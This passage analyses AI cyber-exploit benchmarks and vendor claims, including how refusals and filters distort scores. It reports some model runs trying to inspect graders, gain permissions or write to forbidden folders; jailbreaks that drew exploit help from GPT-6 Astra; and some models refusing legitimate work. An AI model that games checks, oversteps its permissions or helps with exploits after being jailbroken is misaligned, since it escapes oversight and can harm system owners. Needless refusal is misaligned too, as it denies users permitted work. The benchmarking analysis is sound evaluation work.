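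They also say that they never had access to Mythos. Anthropic ran all the Claude models on its own infrastructure, using the benchmark's harness and grader, and sent back the results. Cheng and colleagues confirm this. An appendix to the paper appears to be wrong in saying that Anthropic had no involvement in the measurements and that the authors ran every experiment themselves.

This arrangement casts little doubt on Mythos's successes, because Lee and Brumley had the exploits and could rerun them. Failures are harder to check, because if a filter had stopped Opus 4.7 partway through, rerunning its unfinished file would only show that the file didn't work. Lee and Brumley do not record which classifiers were active in any model's runs, including the runs at Anthropic.

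The lowest tier gives indirect evidence about refusals. GPT-5.5 ran the faulty code in 121 of its 123 plain runs, so at most two could have ended in a refusal before that point. Opus 4.7 ran it in 122. A filter therefore cannot have routinely blocked either model at the start of the task.

A safeguard could still have blocked the public models at a later stage. Running the faulty code mostly requires reading the repair, whereas tiers 3 and above require building parts of an attack. A safeguard would be most likely to intervene at those tiers, which is also where the public models get stuck. Their results would look much the same whether they lacked the skill or a safeguard stopped them from using it.

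### What the refusal audit found

Lee and Brumley applied eleven automatic checks to the transcripts after the runs. One searches the model's text for refusals, such as "I can't help with that". Another checks whether the provider answered with a different model from the one requested, which can happen when a cyber policy reroutes a request. They exclude any run with such a fallback. They have no fixed rule for refusals, except that they look more closely before counting the result.

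The paper gives no refusal count, but its other figures suggest an upper limit. In 615 plain runs, the audit raised 21 high-severity and 444 medium-severity findings. All 21 high-severity findings were attempts to inspect the grader, get extra permissions or write to forbidden folders, so none concerned rerouting. Of the medium-severity findings, 429 concerned memory addresses that a model had hard-coded in its exploit. According to the website, refusal language is the only other check with a medium rating. If the paper used the same ratings and counted each exploit as one finding, at most 15 findings were refusals, in no more than 2.4% of runs.

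The 615 runs are only part of the plain arm. Nine models with three runs at each of 41 flaws would make 1,107 runs, while five models would make exactly 615. Five of the benchmark's models come from companies other than Anthropic, so the published audit figures probably cover those five and exclude the Claude models.

The search could also miss refusals because it looks for particular phrases. It would not detect a provider's block that came back as an error or an empty reply, or a run in which the model stopped without explanation. Across the five non-Anthropic models, 86 of the 615 plain runs never reached the faulty code, 33 of them with Gemini and 25 with GLM. If no more than 15 runs contained a refusal in words, most of those 86 ended for some other reason, which could be a server fault, a filter or something else. Lee and Brumley have published the transcripts of the public models,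 so another researcher could check why those runs ended.

### Where 21 of 41 comes from

In the paper, Mythos reached code execution on 18 flaws in the plain arm and 16 in the coached arm. A higher figure circulated after a presentation at the Infosecurity Europe trade show. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark* (2026) reports that Mythos, with occasional human hints, reached the top tier on 21 flaws and averaged 9.90 flags out of 16. The Decoder gives the same account.

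The total of 21 combines the two arms. The website's results show code execution on 13 flaws in both arms, five in the plain arm only and three in the coached arm only. The average of 9.90 covers only the coached arm, so the two reports pair figures from different sets of runs. Also, the harness sent the hints automatically, not a person.

A model that exploits a flaw in one run out of three, on average, has a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in three runs and a 91% chance in six. The rise from 18 to 21 is therefore no evidence that coaching helped Mythos, and the drop from 18 to 16 is too small to show that it hurt.

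The number of runs doesn't explain the difference. According to a footnote in the paper, Anthropic's models made five runs at each flaw in each arm, but the headline figures use only three. Lee and Brumley took the three with the lowest identification numbers, whatever their results, so that every model had the same number of chances. The 21 is also based on three runs per arm.

GPT-5.5's figure changed too. Infosecurity Magazine credits it with two top-tier results, while the paper reports one case of code execution. The website adds a second flaw from runs that combined Codex with coaching, a setup the paper does not include.

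Brumley told the audience that Mythos could exploit an already repaired Chrome flaw about 50% of the time. That matches the 21 of 41 flaws it exploited at least once in six runs, but the success rate for a single run is lower. On the 18 flaws it exploited in the plain arm, the median was two successes in three runs. If the average was also two, 36 of the 123 runs in that arm succeeded, or about 29%. Brumley cautioned that results on V8 might not carry over to other targets, such as web applications.

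Brumley's claim about GPT-5.5 is harder to reconcile with the data. In a post for Bugcrowd, a security company where he is chief AI and science officer, he wrote that the model got past the V8 sandbox on around 50% of the flaws. In the paper, it did so on two of 41 in the plain arm and one in each of the other arms. The website shows ten, even with Codex and coaching together. He may have confused control outside the sandbox with control inside it, which GPT-5.5 achieved on 20 to 22 flaws with coaching or Codex.

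Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, takes its ExploitBench results from the public leaderboard, so agreement between the two lists does not rule out such errors.

### ExploitGym: 120 successes with filters off, none with them on

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a second benchmark from the same month, shows how default safeguards can affect a score. It contains 898 flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. Here the model does get a proof of concept, but by default it doesn't see the repair. It has to turn the proof of concept into an exploit that retrieves a secret from a protected part of the target.

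Each model gets one attempt of up to two hours, in a command-line tool recommended for it. In the main test, the standard defences are off. An attempt succeeds only if the model retrieves the secret and a second AI agent confirms that the model used the intended flaw and not an easier one nearby.

| Model | Secrets retrieved | Successes | Successes in V8 | V8 successes repeated with defences on |
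|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 38 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 27 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's and Anthropic's verified access programmes, which turn off the filters but leave the models' trained refusals in place. They counted 36 refusals from GPT-5.4 and 23 from GLM-5.1. They name no equivalent programme for Gemini or GLM, so it is unclear what filters applied to those two models.

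The scores count refused tasks as failures. GPT-5.4 solved 54 of 898 tasks, or 6.0%. Excluding its 36 refusals would raise its score to 6.3%, and counting them all as solved would raise it to 10.0%, still below GPT-5.5's 13.4%.

The researchers then turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, and its successes fell from 120 to none. In 88.2% of cases, the filters blocked the model before it had used a single tool. In the rest, they stopped it after an average of 4.4 requests, while it was still surveying the target. GPT-5.5 therefore scores 13.4% for a vetted researcher and zero for an ordinary customer who makes the request openly. The test used only the standard prompt, so someone who disguised the request might get further.

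GPT-5.5 reached the faulty code in 121 of 123 ExploitBench runs, which would have been very unlikely if it had faced the same filters there. The researchers' verified access therefore seems to have worked, even though the paper mentions only a general API.

### How much of the gap is ability

Lee and Brumley attribute the public models' failures to the models' reasoning. They point out that Mythos completed the task in the same environment with the same number of turns, and that failed runs did not cluster at the 300-turn limit. This evidence shows that the benchmark can be completed and makes it unlikely that a lack of turns was the main problem. It cannot rule out a filter or learned reluctance, because Mythos's success doesn't show why another model failed.

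GPT-5.5 probably trails Mythos mainly because it is less capable. On ExploitGym's V8 flaws, also tested with filters off, Mythos leads 38 to 27 when V8's defences are off. It leads 17 to 3 when the sandbox and other defences are on, as they are in ExploitBench. Mythos was therefore much better at getting past V8's defences on two benchmarks with different harnesses and graders. This agreement is imperfect evidence, because ExploitGym turned the defences on only for tasks that each model had already solved without them.

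Part of the gap depends on the set-up. GPT-5.5 gained control outside the sandbox on two flaws in ExploitBench's plain arm but on ten with both Codex and coaching, so the plain result evidently understates its abilities. The added help hardly narrows the gap in code execution, where GPT-5.5's best result is two flaws, compared with 18 for Mythos without help.

The reason for Opus 4.7's low score is less clear. With filters off in ExploitGym, it solved three V8 tasks, and none once the defences were turned on, which suggests limited ability. But it often stopped early after deciding that a flaw was not exploitable. It spent an average of 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for the older Opus 4.6, and solved fewer than half as many tasks. It may have misjudged the flaws, or its safety training may have made it quick to give up, and neither would appear in a log as a refusal.

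The evidence does not show how much of the gap between Mythos and Gemini, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax comes from ability, because the ExploitBench paper lists no safeguard settings for those four and some of their runs ended too early to show what they could do. A fair test would run every model with its filters off and report written refusals, blocks and early exits separately. The 18-to-0 result is best read as a comparison between Mythos and eight other models under partly unknown conditions.

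### Anthropic's account and the authors' ties

Cheng and colleagues correctly state that ExploitBench's figure of 21 of 41 combines both arms, a point the press reports got wrong. They also write that every model in ExploitGym had an identical prompt, but according to Wang and colleagues, Mythos had an extra file of instructions. It is unknown how much, if at all, the file helped Mythos.

Anthropic also ran the Mythos and Opus 4.6 trials in ExploitGym, with Claude as the only judge of each success. For other models, Claude and a second AI judge checked each success, and people settled disagreements. When the researchers compared the judges with human experts, Claude wrongly accepted two of the 28 exploits that used an unrelated flaw, while the other judge made no mistakes. At that rate, about five of Mythos's 157 successes would be errors, too few to affect its lead over GPT-5.5.

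Mythos had the highest total on both benchmarks, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that it outperformed every other model on both. On Linux kernel flaws, however, GPT-5.5 had 22 successes to Mythos's 12, and 8 to 3 with defences on. Of the kernel results, Cheng and colleagues mention only that Mythos was one of two models that could exploit the kernel often.

Two of the account's five authors, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, also co-wrote the ExploitGym paper, so the account is not an independent check on that benchmark. The paper also has co-authors from OpenAI and Google. According to the paper, the academic authors designed the benchmark and methods, while the companies gave feedback, arranged access to their models and helped with some experiments.

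ExploitBench has fewer authors but similar ties. Lee is a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, where Brumley is a professor. OpenAI and Anthropic donated the API credits for testing their own models. Bugcrowd, Brumley's other employer, sells AI labs software environments for training models to find and exploit flaws, and his post promotes these alongside the benchmark. Bugcrowd therefore gains if labs compete for higher ExploitBench scores. Automatic grading and published transcripts make it hard for that interest to affect the count of successes, but a company can still promote the most striking number, as the post did with 50% for GPT-5.5.

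## GPT-6 Astra: OpenAI's cyber scores and the model on sale

When Lee and Brumley published ExploitBench in May 2026, GPT-5.5 could not use any of the 41 flaws in the plain arm to run its own code. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and claimed 100% on the same benchmark. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI also says that the version on sale refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits, the kind of work the benchmark tests.

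Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, one level above "High". A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had to test Astra with its safeguards off to decide on the rating, and then put some of the results in the table that customers read.

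### Five rows and their footnotes

OpenAI's table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, three Claude models, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini has no score in any of the table's five cybersecurity rows.

| Benchmark | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | "Fable 5.1" | "Fable 5" | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100.0% | 78.5% | – | – | 70% |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 30.3% | 30.4% | 28.4% | 22.0% |
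| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | 39.0% | 5.5% | – | – | – |
| SRE-Bench | 88.0% | 55.9% | – | – | 12.5% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 85.4% | 79.1% | – | – | – |

In these rows, OpenAI fills in five of the 20 cells for rival companies' models. Two of those five scores belong to a different model from the one named in the column heading.

SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does without its source code. It has 262 tasks, and a model must meet six objectives to get credit for a task. SEC-Bench Pro has 183 flaws for a model to find in V8 and SpiderMonkey, which both run JavaScript.

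The next table gives the conditions behind each row. They come from the announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and *Path to Astra* (2026), an OpenAI post from two days before the launch.

| Benchmark | Safeguards on Astra | Attempts per task | Harness | Source of rivals' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Production safeguards off | Five, combined | OpenAI's own infrastructure | Not given for Opus 5 |
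| ExploitGym | Production safeguards off | Not given | Official version 1, with no time limit | Mythos for both Fable columns; not given for Opus 5 |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | Daybreak Blue, a verified access programme | Probably ten, averaged | OpenAI's adaptation, with a 300-turn limit | No rivals |
| SRE-Bench | Not given | One | Not given | Not given for Opus 5 |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Not given | Not given | May 2026 edition, with OpenAI's changes to the grading | No rivals |

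Each score is also the model's highest across all reasoning-effort settings. Picking the best of several noisy results raises the score slightly, and a customer who uses one setting for everything may see weaker performance.

The phrase "without production safeguards" does not make clear which safeguards were off. OpenAI can switch off a classifier, but that does not remove refusal training, which is part of the model's weights. For some of its biology tests, OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version of Astra, without the usual refusals, but it does not mention such a version for the cyber benchmarks. OpenAI adds to the doubt in a *Path to Astra* chart caption, where it describes the Astra results as reflecting Daybreak Blue access, which loosens some safeguards and keeps others.

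All these descriptions rule out the default product. But a vetted security company can expect similar performance if Astra scored 100% with Daybreak Blue, and can infer much less if the score came from a special internal version.

### Five chances at each old flaw

OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at each ExploitBench flaw and combined the flags from all of them. If any attempt ended in code execution, the flaw counted as 100%. OpenAI then averaged the 41 percentages.

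A perfect average therefore means that Astra achieved code execution on all 41 flaws at least once. Sol's 78.5% can include partial credit, because a flaw with 12 of the 16 flags counts as 75% in the average even if the model never ran any code. Sol could have fully exploited as many as 32 flaws or, in principle, none, since a model can collect 15 flags without the last one.

A model can also fail some of its five attempts at each flaw and still get a perfect score. A model that succeeds in 60% of its attempts at every flaw has a 99% chance of at least one success in five, and about a 66% chance of a perfect score across all 41 flaws. At 50%, the chance of a perfect score falls to 27%. Astra's true rate is probably higher than either, because it scored 100% even at the lowest effort that OpenAI tested. But a customer who runs it once per flaw should not expect it to succeed every time.

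Astra's perfect score at the lowest effort also means the benchmark is now too easy to show how well the model would do on harder tasks, or whether extra effort would help.

OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated because Astra's training data may have included information about these flaws. In an example from the system card, OpenAI gave Astra the description and patch for a 2023 flaw, CVE-2023-6702, and Astra failed to write a working exploit for it. Astra then recalled a different flaw, CVE-2024-0517, and used that to run its code. This is possible because an old version of V8 contains flaws that were discovered later, and a model trained on information about them can exploit one of those instead of the assigned flaw. OpenAI presents this as an example of inflation, which implies that the run received full credit.

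This is still a hacking skill that would help an attacker facing an unpatched browser, but it is weaker evidence that Astra could exploit a flaw nobody has written about. Gooding points out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the benchmark supplies the flaw, the repair and the debugging tools, so a perfect score doesn't show that Astra can break into any given browser on its own.

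ExploitGym is partly protected against the same shortcut. In its second check, an AI judge rejects any exploit that uses the wrong flaw, but this does not stop a model from remembering the correct flaw.

### Twenty newer flaws

To reduce the problem, OpenAI built a second version of ExploitBench from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. Astra scored 39.0% on it, down from 100% on the first version, but the 61-point drop may not all be due to memory.

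That reading is wrong, mainly because OpenAI scored the two tests differently. On the newer set, it reports how often the models achieved code execution. If each of the 20 flaws had one result, every score would be a multiple of 5%. OpenAI's published scores are 39.0%, 31.5%, 11.5% and 5.5%, all multiples of 0.5%, which would fit an average over 200 runs, ten for each flaw. If so, 39.0% is the success rate for a single run, while the 100% on the older test allows five runs.

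We estimate that with five attempts at each flaw in the newer set, Astra would exploit between 39% and about 92% of them at least once. The result would be 39% if it always succeeded on the same flaws and never on the rest, and about 92% if it had the same 39% chance on every flaw. Memory may therefore explain most of the drop from 100% or very little of it. OpenAI also warns that some of the 20 flaws may not allow code execution under the test's rules, in which case no model could reach 100%.

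The comparison with Sol is also imprecise. In a footnote, OpenAI calls Sol's 5.5% an artefact of the 300-turn limit, which customers don't face, and says that Sol reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. An appendix that OpenAI added to the system card on 22 September gives Astra 31.5% instead of the launch table's 39.0%, without explaining the change. Astra is well ahead either way, with a sevenfold lead using the launch table's figures and a lead of less than threefold using the least favourable pair. That pair probably mixes two set-ups, so it gives a lower limit on the lead rather than a better estimate.

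During these runs, Astra also found and exploited two zero-days, flaws that nobody had reported before. It couldn't have recalled these from published reports, so they are better evidence of new ability than the perfect score.

### Mythos in the Fable columns

In a footnote, OpenAI says the Fable scores for ExploitGym "come from Mythos, which is Fable with fewer safeguards". The 30.4% listed under Fable 5.1 is therefore a Mythos score, and Anthropic gives Mythos only to selected organisations.

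OpenAI gained nothing by listing Mythos instead of the public Fable 5.1. When Anthropic ran the original Fable 5 on cyber tests with fallback off, the model made no progress. If Fable 5.1 behaves the same way, it would have scored near zero in an honest test of the public product, against Astra's 42.4%. Readers would have mistaken what was mostly a difference in safeguards for an enormous lead in ability. Mythos scores 30.4%, which is 12 points behind Astra and about level with Sol's 30.3%.

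The 12-point gap is not quite a like-for-like comparison. OpenAI removed a six-hour time limit for its own two models and reports that this made little difference because they work quickly. It does not say what time limit Mythos had, or how many safeguards Mythos still had when run with "fewer". Any that remained could have lowered its score.

Wang and colleagues measured a 13.4% success rate for GPT-5.5 on 898 flaws, with a limit of two hours. OpenAI used a later version of the test that has 869 flaws, allows more time, keeps the model offline and stops it from installing extra software. The extra time may explain part of the rise from 13.4% to 42.4%, though the new restrictions may have lowered the score.

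The scores for Claude Opus 5 are harder to judge because OpenAI does not say who ran the tests or whether Anthropic's classifiers were on. This matters most on SRE-Bench, where Opus 5 scored 12.5% and Astra 88.0%. When Vals AI tested Fable 5.1 on a benchmark of the same name and size, substitute models took part in 74% of the tasks. If the classifiers on Opus 5 are similarly sensitive, many of its failures could be blocked requests. Opus 5 may also be bad at reading compiled programs. The published scores can't separate these explanations, so the 75-point gap is not a reliable measure of the difference in ability.

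Elsewhere in the same table, OpenAI handles Claude's refusals in other ways:

- On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and let Opus 5 answer whatever Fable 5.1 refused. The 58.1% under Fable 5.1 is a blended score.
- On three biology and chemistry tests, OpenAI leaves both Fable models out because they refuse most of the questions.
- On GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, Fable 5 has 92.6% and no footnote about refusals. Vals AI's strict score for the public model in June was 55.56%. Unless Anthropic had loosened the classifiers a great deal, the 92.6% must include answers from a substitute or come from Mythos.

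So a column headed "Claude Fable 5.1" can hold a restricted model's score in one row, a blended score in another, and a dash that stands for refusals in a third. Each choice is defensible for its own row, but together they make the scores in the column hard to compare.

### What an ordinary customer gets

At launch, OpenAI told defenders they could use Astra for tasks such as secure code review and patching, but that it would refuse more advanced work. The company planned to loosen the restrictions over the following weeks for members of Daybreak, its programme for security users. Daybreak Blue access affects these tasks most.

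OpenAI tested Sol and Astra on a range of security tasks, with and without Daybreak Blue, and its system card reports how many they completed. In the table, "red-teaming" means simulated attacks that the target's owner has agreed to.

| Type of task | Sol, default | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, default | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
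| Cyber red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Astra beats Sol on all five benchmarks in the vendor table, but by default it completes slightly less of both kinds of work. A company without verified access that upgraded from Sol in September would have got no more proofs of concept from Astra, even though it is the more capable model.

Daybreak Blue also has limits. Even with that access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the advanced cyber requests in a separate test. OpenAI presents this as intended, since many of those requests fall outside what the programme permits. Vetted users therefore can't assume they have access to Astra's full cyber capability.

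OpenAI doesn't publish an ExploitBench score for Astra under production safeguards, but it does report that its testers tried known jailbreaks, and systematic variations on them, against the safeguarded model and that none produced a successful exploit on the benchmark. Searches for new jailbreaks did get Astra to give some help with writing exploits, and OpenAI then added further protections. Wang and colleagues had found the same contrast with GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym.

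Astra may refuse more often as an outside test goes on. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it can apply a stricter refusal boundary to users it has flagged as higher risk. A tester who sends several hundred requests for browser exploits from one account looks very much like such a user. The refusal boundary might then be stricter for the last hundred tasks than for the first hundred, so the order of the tasks could affect the score.

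OpenAI runs a second monitor that can stop a task when it detects unauthorised actions by Astra itself, rather than misuse by the customer. If it pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. In the API, the task ends. OpenAI does not apply this monitor in its older Chat Completions API, where Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time. A tester should log these stops separately from refusals, since the request may have been acceptable.

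### The 91.5% refusal rate

Two days before the launch, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. The 91.5% figure is Astra's refusal rate in those tests, not its refusal rate for all cyber requests.

For this test, OpenAI had other AI models write a fixed set of prompts designed to trick GPT models into giving harmful help. It then sent the prompts to each model with the production classifiers off and counted how often the model refused. A higher score is better because it means fewer of the tricks worked. The test contains no ordinary security work, so it can't measure how much legitimate work Astra refuses.

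The comparison also favours Astra because the attackers wrote their prompts to get past earlier models. OpenAI says low scores for GPT-5.5 and Sol are therefore to be expected. OpenAI also trained Astra to resist this kind of attack. Half of the prompts came from an attacker whose work OpenAI had kept out of the training, but those prompts were also written for older models. The margin of error is about three points for Astra and five for Sol, so chance can't explain the gap. It is uncertain how much of the gap would remain against attackers who had studied Astra. In a separate test, where attackers adapted their approach over several turns, Astra also did better than earlier models.

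A high refusal rate does not always show good judgement, either. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model that OpenAI released later in September, refused 87.5% of the same cyber prompts, while the stronger GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

Astra can score both 100% on ExploitBench and 91.5% on the jailbreak test because the first measures how well it does when it attempts a task and the second measures how often it refuses. The share of tasks it completes for a user is roughly the share it attempts multiplied by its success rate on those attempts. If Astra's success rate on proofs of concept is about 92%, as it is with Daybreak Blue, then a default completion rate of 2.4% means that only about 2.6% of the tasks got through. Doubling the model's ability could not help much, because nearly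 all of the loss comes from refusals and blocks.

OpenAI accounts for refusals when it tests Astra on biology. One test has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge. Astra answered 38 correctly (63.33%) and refused or only partly answered another 16. Counting those 16 as correct gives 90%, and leaving them out gives 38 of 44, or 86%. OpenAI's warning threshold is 80%, so Astra is below it only if the 16 count as wrong. OpenAI used the 90% figure, the cautious choice for a risk assessment, and also published the 63.33%. The vendor table does not give both kinds of score for the cyber tests.

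### Irregular's 86 of 226

OpenAI also had outside companies test Astra, including the AI security firm Irregular. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%) in the firm's FrontierCyber benchmark, while Sol solved 34 (15%).

FrontierCyber avoids the main weakness of ExploitBench. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, the model is given a real system, such as a phone, a database or a router, and a fixed goal, such as reading a protected file. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look. The model proves it succeeded by recovering a hidden value that it could see only by reaching the goal. Some challenges use old software versions with known flaws, but many use current software, in which the model has to find a new flaw.

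| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Irregular has to predict each challenge's difficulty before any model has solved it, and these results suggest that its middle difficulty bands are rough guesses. The overall rise from 34 to 86 doesn't depend on those bands.

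Timing could matter more, because many of the targets are current products and a challenge gets easier once somebody publishes a flaw in one of them. Irregular therefore insists that models face the same snapshot of the benchmark at the same time. It used the same snapshot for Sol and Astra but does not give the dates of the runs. If it tested Sol some months earlier, Astra may have had a small advantage.

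Neither Irregular nor OpenAI states which safeguards were on during Irregular's tests. The system card does say that SecureBio, which tested Astra on biology, ran its capability tests with the production classifiers off. The results suggest that Irregular had reduced safeguards too. Astra succeeded in every attempt at Irregular's smaller challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, whereas the default version completed only 2.4% of the proofs of concept in OpenAI's own test. It seems unlikely that a model with ordinary customer restrictions could have done so well on Irregular's challenges. This is still an inference, and the result of 86 of 226 can't be fairly compared with results for public products until Irregular or OpenAI confirms the setting.

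Irregular's work is partly independent, since the firm designed the challenges, checked the solutions and published its own account. But Irregular writes that it "worked with OpenAI", and OpenAI had the results ready for the system card on launch day, so it must have given Irregular access before the release. A lab that grants access controls which version the tester sees and for how long, and it can refuse access next time. Irregular thanks OpenAI in its post for its commitment to testing, and neither company's account mentions who paid. None of this is evidence that the count is wrong, and a firm could hardly have tested Astra with reduced safeguards without OpenAI's cooperation. But nobody outside the arrangement has reproduced the result, and it describes the model OpenAI supplied, which may differ from the one a customer can rent.

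OpenAI's system card lists browsers among the targets that Astra attacked successfully in Irregular's tests. Irregular's own account adds that it had disabled the browser's content sandbox, so the exploit it describes would not take over an ordinary browser without a second flaw. Both OpenAI and Irregular report that Astra never broke into a fully hardened target in these tests.

OpenAI's own experts did see that happen when they tested Astra without production safeguards. After 29 hours, it built an attack that escaped a browser's sandbox, though the browser version lacked some of the usual defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It had web access and could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants, while Irregular kept its tests off the public internet. These differences in resources may explain why only OpenAI's experts saw Astra succeed.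 They are also a reason to treat even a score with safeguards off as a lower limit on what the model can do.

### Whether the ceiling belongs in a vendor table

OpenAI's method is right for deciding how dangerous Astra is, because that depends on the most it can do. Defenders need to know this too, because if one company can build a model that exploits every flaw in a public set, others will probably follow, and some may control access less carefully.

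OpenAI used Mythos for the same purpose, because if it had compared an unrestricted Astra with a blocked Fable, Fable's scores would have reflected its filters rather than its developer's research. OpenAI also discloses that it substituted Mythos for Fable, gives no Fable scores on the three tests where the Fable models refuse most of the questions, and includes results where Astra scores lower, such as the Artificial Analysis index, with 61.2 for Astra and 65.7 for Fable 5.1.

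But people use the table to choose a product. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst's note from the day after the launch, Patience (2026) describes Astra as ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on most of OpenAI's comparisons. The column headings name those models, but in the cyber rows Gemini has no score and the only figure under Fable 5.1 comes from Mythos. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports in one bullet point that exploit creation is blocked and in the next that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. Both are correct, but they describe different configurations.

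OpenAI encourages the confusion by where it puts the information. The 100% score appears near the top of the announcement, in a list of Astra's achievements, with no mention of safeguards. Further down, OpenAI explains that the safeguards were off and alludes to the problem of earlier exposure. The five attempts and the exploit that Astra recalled from another flaw appear only in the system card. The footnote about Mythos is the last of 17.

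Astra leads 42.4% to 30.4% in the ExploitGym row, but ordinary customers can't buy either level of performance. The row is a fair, if slightly uneven, comparison of what two companies' models can do with fewer restrictions. It gives a security team no reason to choose Astra over Fable 5.1, because both would refuse some of the team's work and the table doesn't show which would refuse more.

OpenAI could fix most of this by adding a column for Astra as sold and another for Astra with Daybreak Blue. It already has such figures for proofs of concept, 2.4% and 92%, and a security team would learn more from them than from the 100%.

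## Vals CyberBench: the same model with ordinary and verified access

In Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a leaderboard dated 5 November, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 55.36% with ordinary access and 74.58% in a row marked "CVP". This almost certainly stands for Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic's verified access programme. GPT-6 Astra scores 41.07% on the same tasks and ranks 45th out of 48.

### Sixty crashes and 56 repairs

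CyberBench tests whether a model can find and repair bugs in open-source software. The bugs come from OSS-Fuzz, a service that feeds large numbers of inputs into programs to make them crash. Most are memory errors in compiled code. The benchmark leaves out web applications, login systems, malware and network break-ins.

In the PoC track, which has 60 tasks, the model gets a project's source code, the compiled program and some basic details, but no description of the bug and no input that causes a crash. It has to produce a file that crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the repaired one. This is harder than the standard task in *CyberGym* (2026), the benchmark whose method Vals adapted, because that task includes a description of the bug. Vals also chose bugs from after the period that CyberGym covers, so models are less likely to have seen them in training.

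A file that crashes a program is far less dangerous than the exploits in ExploitBench. It roughly matches that benchmark's tier 4, where a model has triggered a flaw but has no control over the program.

In each of the Patch track's 56 tasks, the model starts with the crashing file and the crash report, and edits the source code to remove the bug. The grader compiles the edited code and checks that the file no longer causes the memory error. It then compares the program's behaviour with that of the maintainers' repaired version, using inputs the model has not seen.

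On a bug in libxml2, a library for reading XML files, DeepSeek V4 Flash changed the code around the crash and failed, while GPT-5.5 passed with a deeper change to how the parser manages its data. But a pass doesn't guarantee that the underlying weakness is gone, because a model can pass with a narrower repair than the maintainers made. In OpenSC, software for smart cards, three models passed with short changes to one file, while the maintainers' broader fix covered two other files.

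Every model runs in the same harness, mini-swe-agent. For version 1.1, Vals AI reran the tests without internet access and with a stricter grader, and kept only the patch tasks it could grade reliably. Scores from version 1 are not comparable with those from version 1.1.

Some providers block these requests even though the tests are authorised and run in a sandbox. Vals counts a refusal as a failure. It shows blended scores by default, and readers can switch to strict ones. Icons mark results affected by refusals or fallbacks, and hovering over an icon shows how many there were and which models answered.

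Vals AI (2026) reported in July that strict scoring lowered Claude Opus 5's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 84.64% to 81.27% but did not change its published CyberBench score. Either the fallback model, Opus 4.8, had solved none of the CyberBench tasks it took over, or Vals had already counted those tasks as failures.

### What makes up Astra's 41.07%

The overall score is the unweighted average of the two track scores, so each PoC adds 0.83 points, each patch adds 0.89, and only certain totals are possible. About one in six percentages would match a possible total by chance, but 46 of the 48 published scores match one exactly. The other two are off by 0.01, which would happen if Vals rounded each track's score before averaging. The match also implies that each task has a single pass-or-fail result.

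A model that produces no PoCs can therefore score at most 50%. With no PoCs, 46 patches would give Astra's 41.07%, and 44 would give GPT-6.1 Sol's 39.29%. But 15 PoCs add as much to the score as 14 patches, so Astra could also have got its score with 15 PoCs and 32 patches, or with 30 PoCs and 18 patches.

The other low scores in the table make a count of zero PoCs much more likely, because all six of the lowest scores fit that count.

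| Model | Score | Patches, if it produced no PoCs | Time per test | Tokens per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 43.75% | 49 | 7m34s | Not given |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 43.75% | 49 | 9m49s | 8.24m |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.07% | 46 | 4m10s | Not given |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 39.29% | 44 | 3m42s | Not given |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 29.46% | 33 | 50m32s | 7.69m |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 28.57% | 32 | 9m40s | Not given |

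A total can fit this pattern only if the number of PoCs is zero or a multiple of 15. Among the other 42 models, three totals meet that condition, about as many as expected by chance. All six of the lowest scores would be very unlikely to meet it if those models were producing PoCs at ordinary rates.

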